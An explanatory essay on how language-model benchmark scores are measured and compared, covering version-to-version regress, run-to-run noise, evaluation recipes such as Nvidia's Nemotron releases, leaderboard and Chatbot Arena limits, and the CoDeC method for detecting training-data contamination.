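Foundation models show the same pattern. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 0.4% higher than the older GPT-4 Turbo on MMMU, a difference of about four of 900 questions. In every discipline, GPT-4o's losses on some questions nearly cancelled out its gains on others. A developer who read only the overall scores might have concluded that switching models would change almost nothing.

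But two runs of the same model also differ, and these differences show up as progress and regress when versions are compared. Srivastava and colleagues measured this by training a simple credit risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed, and repeating the process 25 times. On average, the second model kept 94.5% of the first one's correct predictions, and about 4% of all cases regressed without any update.

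The baseline for judging regress in a foundation model should therefore come from comparing the model with itself. *Eureka* allows a rough estimate, because GPT-4 Turbo's grades differed on 10.7% of the MMMU questions across three runs. When the runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two runs would differ on about 7% of questions. Half of that, between 3% and 4%, would appear as regress and the other half as progress. A regress rate of 4% in a comparison with GPT-4o would therefore not be alarming, but 10% would be.

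By the same method, the baseline is about 2% for both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet was better than Opus in all six MMMU disciplines, but the update also brought regression of 5% to 15% across them, with the most in technology and engineering. Noise could explain some of the lower figures but not the higher ones.

The clearest evidence comes from the Llama models on Kitab, the benchmark about authors' books. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same results on every repeat in the sample. After the update from 3 to 3.1, the share of listed books that met the stated condition fell by at least 10 percentage points on 16.6% of questions and rose by at least that much on 22.2%. Since neither model's results varied between runs, the update must have caused these changes.

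Regress was almost the same for the GPT models, at 17.0%, but this figure is much harder to interpret. Their results for a single question typically varied by 7 or 8 points from one run to the next, close to the 10-point threshold for counting a change. To find out how much of the 17% was due to the update, an evaluator would have to run both versions several times and subtract the changes that appear between runs of the same version.

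## Open evaluation and the limits of leaderboards

Comparing two versions of a model over several runs works only if every run uses the same test, and tests with the same benchmark name can differ. Evaluators who want outsiders to check a score therefore publish an evaluation recipe, which includes the prompts, settings, code versions and scoring rules needed to rerun the test. The recipe should also explain how the software extracts the answer from a model's reply. Logs of the original run help too, because some causes of a score are recorded only there.

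### How the setup moves a score

Changing the prompt can change which model comes first. When Balachandran and colleagues told the models to answer the 900 MMMU questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 2.2 points. They then told each model that it was an expert in the subject and asked it to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o gained 8.3 points and Claude gained 4.3, which put GPT-4o about 2 points ahead. With 900 questions, either lead could be luck, but GPT-4o's 8.3-point gain on the same questions is too large to be luck. A developer can therefore use a different prompt from a rival's and honestly report a much higher MMMU score without having a better model.

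Evaluation settings include the tools a model may use, and a benchmark run with a working search tool is a different test from the same benchmark run without one. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* (Chlebus, 2026) describes a run at Nvidia of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The model could execute Python code but had no search tool. It wrote code to query Google, reached a page that blocks automated visitors, and produced 100,000-token stretches of reasoning about why it could not click. Two of the 2,158 questions were stuck for seven days, and the run wasted 580 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip).

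Leaderboard scores depend on how software extracts answers from model replies, which is easy to overlook. If a prompt specifies a last line in the form "ANSWER: B" and the model writes "The correct option is B", software that looks only for the specified format will mark the reply wrong, while a more lenient program will mark it right. Balachandran and colleagues note that evaluators often tailor extraction to the model under test, so two models on the same leaderboard may have been scored under different rules.

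Scoring rules matter most for replies that hit the length limit. If 10 of 100 replies are cut off and 72 of the other 90 are correct, the model scores 72% when the evaluator counts the cut-off replies as wrong and 80% when they are excluded. A new release of the test software can change any of these rules, so the recipe should include the code version. It should also include the version of any model that grades the replies.

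Chlebus also describes a problem that only logs would reveal. Nvidia ran a test of reasoning over long documents as a chain of jobs on a shared cluster. When one job ran out of time, the next skipped the finished questions and restarted the others. Slow questions could get two or three attempts while fast ones got one, and two runs of the same model produced different scores.

Suppose 20 of 100 questions are slow, each attempt at them has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and the model correctly answers every question it finishes. With one attempt per question, it scores 90%. A second attempt at the unfinished questions raises the score to about 95%, and neither the prompt nor the scoring code would explain the difference.

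### Eureka's case against rankings

*Eureka* comes with public code and logs. The software splits a test into steps, such as preparing the prompt, querying the model, processing the reply and computing the score, and saves the output of each step to a file. A reader who doubts a result can follow a single question through those files without paying to run the model again.

The team also avoided saturated benchmarks. By 2024, several developers were reporting scores above 85% on the popular ones, and new models often gained only a point or two. Balachandran and colleagues generally picked benchmarks on which all the models they studied, or at least about half, scored below 80% overall or in an important condition. In their post announcing the project, they added that scores near the maximum are less credible, partly because of errors in the answer key. If 3% of a key is wrong, a model that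 answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw them in training.

Because this rule selects tests for being hard, the results are a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use. The selection also goes out of date quickly, and the team expected to retire benchmarks as new models mastered them.

Eureka does not merge its benchmarks into one ranking, partly because earlier research found that rankings averaged over very diverse tests are unstable. Its own image tests show how this happens. Models had to name objects in one test, name objects inside a marked box in another, and say where objects were in a third. The fourth, object detection, required exact coordinates, and all the models did badly on it.

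| Average over | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llava 1.6 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three tests | 80.83 | 79.47 | 79.45 | 78.63 |
| All four tests | 61.49 | 60.80 | 61.85 | 61.46 |

Adding the fourth test moved GPT-4o from third to first and Gemini from second to last, although the models had not changed and Gemini had won more conditions in the first three tests than any other model. All four models finished within about a point of each other, so a ranking would have exaggerated very small differences.

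Other leaderboards use votes instead of answer keys. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and choose the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On the standard chess scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Balachandran and colleagues objected that such ratings can't explain why one model beats another, and that voters often favour longer or more assertive replies. Like an average, a rating can hide differences between models, since one that is strong at programming and weak at writing can get the same rating as one with the opposite strengths.

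The best reply is that votes reflect what users choose on open-ended tasks. A request for a wedding speech has no answer key, so an accuracy benchmark has to leave it out or reduce it to something a program can check. Balachandran and colleagues themselves described these rankings as aligned with real-world users. Site operators could also publish separate ratings for programming and writing, which would answer part of their first objection. For someone choosing a writing assistant, a preference ranking may well be better evidence than anything in Eureka. It is much weaker evidence for a hospital, because a voter who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right has to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

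### "Chart crimes" and the Nemotron recipes

In August 2025 OpenAI published a chart of programming scores in which GPT-5's bar, at 52.8%, was taller than the 69.1% bar for its older model o3. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) used it as an example of poor reporting. Nushi wrote on Bluesky on 9 August that the problem with such "chart crimes" went beyond distorted axes, complaining that companies left competitors out of their charts, omitted error bars and did not disclose the tools and code behind their tests. Readers can easily spot a wrongly drawn bar, but they can't correct for a missing competitor or an unknown prompt by looking at the chart.

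By then Nushi was at Nvidia, which also develops models, so she could help a company do better. Later that month, Nvidia published a guide to rerunning the tests of its Nemotron Nano 9B v2 model. A fuller recipe followed in December with Nemotron 3 Nano. *The Open Evaluation Standard*, a post by Mard, Hulseman and eight colleagues including Nushi, explains that recipe. On Bluesky, Nushi described open evaluation as the last piece needed to make a language model reproducible from end to end.

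The recipe runs on NeMo Evaluator, Nvidia's open-source testing software. From Nvidia's instructions for its Nemotron models, an outsider's rerun goes roughly like this:

1. Download the model, which Nvidia publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
2. Download the configuration files, which contain the prompts, the sampling settings and the scoring rules.
3. Pass the configuration to the launcher, a program that puts the questions to the model and grades the replies.
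4. Compare the new score with the published one. Nvidia says the software also records the configuration, random seeds and software versions, so the outsider can look for the cause of a mismatch.

Because identical runs vary, the outsider needs enough computing power for several of them before reading anything into a small gap.

The recipe doesn't cover every number in the announcement. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B* (2025), the model's public description, an asterisk marks the scores Nvidia measured itself. The others presumably come from the rival developers, whose prompts and settings may have differed. For a later model, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* links to the configurations, a tutorial and a packaged copy of the test software. The shorter recipe in Nvidia's *Stage 4*, a guide for people training the model, covers only some of the benchmarks in the technical report,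 so anyone checking the full set of scores needs the tutorial.

Nvidia has a poor record of including competitors in its benchmark comparisons. Chlebus, who co-wrote the December post, counted the comparisons in seven model releases. Nvidia reported 26 benchmarks for Nemotron 3 Nano and 33 for Nemotron 3 Super, but compared each with only two other models. The other five releases each included three to six. A published recipe reduces the harm, though, because anyone can run it on a competitor that Nvidia left out.

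### Questions that leak into training

Publishing a test makes it easier to check but also easier to train on. Balachandran and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and chose transparency. They could not guarantee that their benchmarks were absent from the models' training data, but argued that a low score is still informative because the model does badly even if it has seen the questions. This argument does not apply to high scores, which may reflect prior exposure to the questions. They also saw signs that public tests can quickly become less useful. Most of the models they tested scored above 97% on DoNotAnswer, a safety benchmark, and they worried that developers were adding such tests to safety filters and training data soon after release.

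Keeping the test questions secret is only a partial remedy, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions, though not the answers. Another option is to publish the program that generates the questions and create a new set for each test, which the team could do for four of its eight benchmarks.

A different approach is to look for signs of contamination in the model. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, a paper Nushi co-wrote, introduced a method called CoDeC. It relies on the fact that a sample question usually helps somebody who has never seen the exam but teaches nothing to somebody who has memorized it. For each question x in a benchmark, CoDeC does the following:

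1. It measures the model's confidence in the text of x, as the average log-probability of each successive token (a word or part of one).
2. It puts another question from the same benchmark in front of x and measures the confidence in x again.
3. It subtracts the first figure from the second to get the change, Δ(x).

The contamination score is the share of questions for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning the example made the model less confident. Computing the score does not require the model to answer the questions.

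Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. In 99.9% of comparisons, CoDeC scored a dataset that a model had trained on higher than one it had not. Three older methods did so in 75.7% to 89.6% of comparisons, and guessing would do so in 50%. But the unseen datasets also differed in kind, and included recent benchmarks, new websites and a computer's system log. A second experiment is more convincing on this point, because training four models further on chosen datasets raised the score for each dataset above 90%.

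The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested scored below 80% on common benchmarks. The ones that came close included models from Nushi's past and present employers, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2024 AIME and one of Nvidia's small Nemotron models on another benchmark. The AIME result is shaky because that test has only 30 questions, and the researchers report stable scores with about 100 or more.

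Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, provided a natural test of CoDeC. Alibaba trained the models on the practice questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, but removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. For one small version, CoDeC gave the practice set a score of 100% and the test set 27%, as it should have. But in the full results, the practice set's score was 70% for the version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 45% for the one with 72 billion. If all the versions trained on the same questions, CoDeC would have failed to detect this in the largest one.

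Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on memory, which would explain such results. If so, CoDeC measures how much a model relies on having memorized a benchmark, not whether it was trained on it, and a low score for a large model can't rule out exposure. A high score doesn't prove exposure either, because training on similar questions can raise it. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its developers had tuned it so heavily for chat that it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a conversation.

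CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues report that existing detectors also struggle when a developer cheats deliberately by training on paraphrased questions. CoDeC did detect rephrased benchmarks in a small model, but that test did not involve anyone trying to evade detection.

The same experiments weaken the case for freshly generated questions. After training on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, a model also had high contamination scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. It had learned the benchmark's style and format as well as particular answers. New questions from the same generator would prevent a model from reciting answers, but it could still benefit from practice on that type of question.

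### Reproducible scores on the wrong test

A successful rerun shows that a score is reproducible, but not that the test measures the right thing. Balachandran and colleagues give the example of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. Developers cite it as evidence of multilingual ability, but the expected answer is just a number, so an outsider could reproduce a model's score exactly and learn almost nothing about how well the model writes in any of the ten languages.

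Whoever publishes the recipe also chooses the tests. A company can disclose every setting for 30 benchmarks and leave out a 31st on which its model did badly. NeMo Evaluator lets users add their own benchmarks, so outsiders can fill such gaps if they think of the missing test and can afford to run it. Eureka was selective too, reporting language results only for English and leaving mathematics and planning for later.

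Even well-chosen tests usually examine a model by itself. Balachandran and colleagues called such evaluations a small piece of the puzzle and asked for rigorous, frequent studies of people using whole systems in realistic settings. An assistant that guides someone through a repair, for instance, has to judge when to interrupt. The interface and the user's trust in the system also affect the outcome. In the defect-spotting game of Bansal and colleagues, an update that made the AI more accurate reduced team performance. The researchers could detect this only because they had people play the game with the AI.
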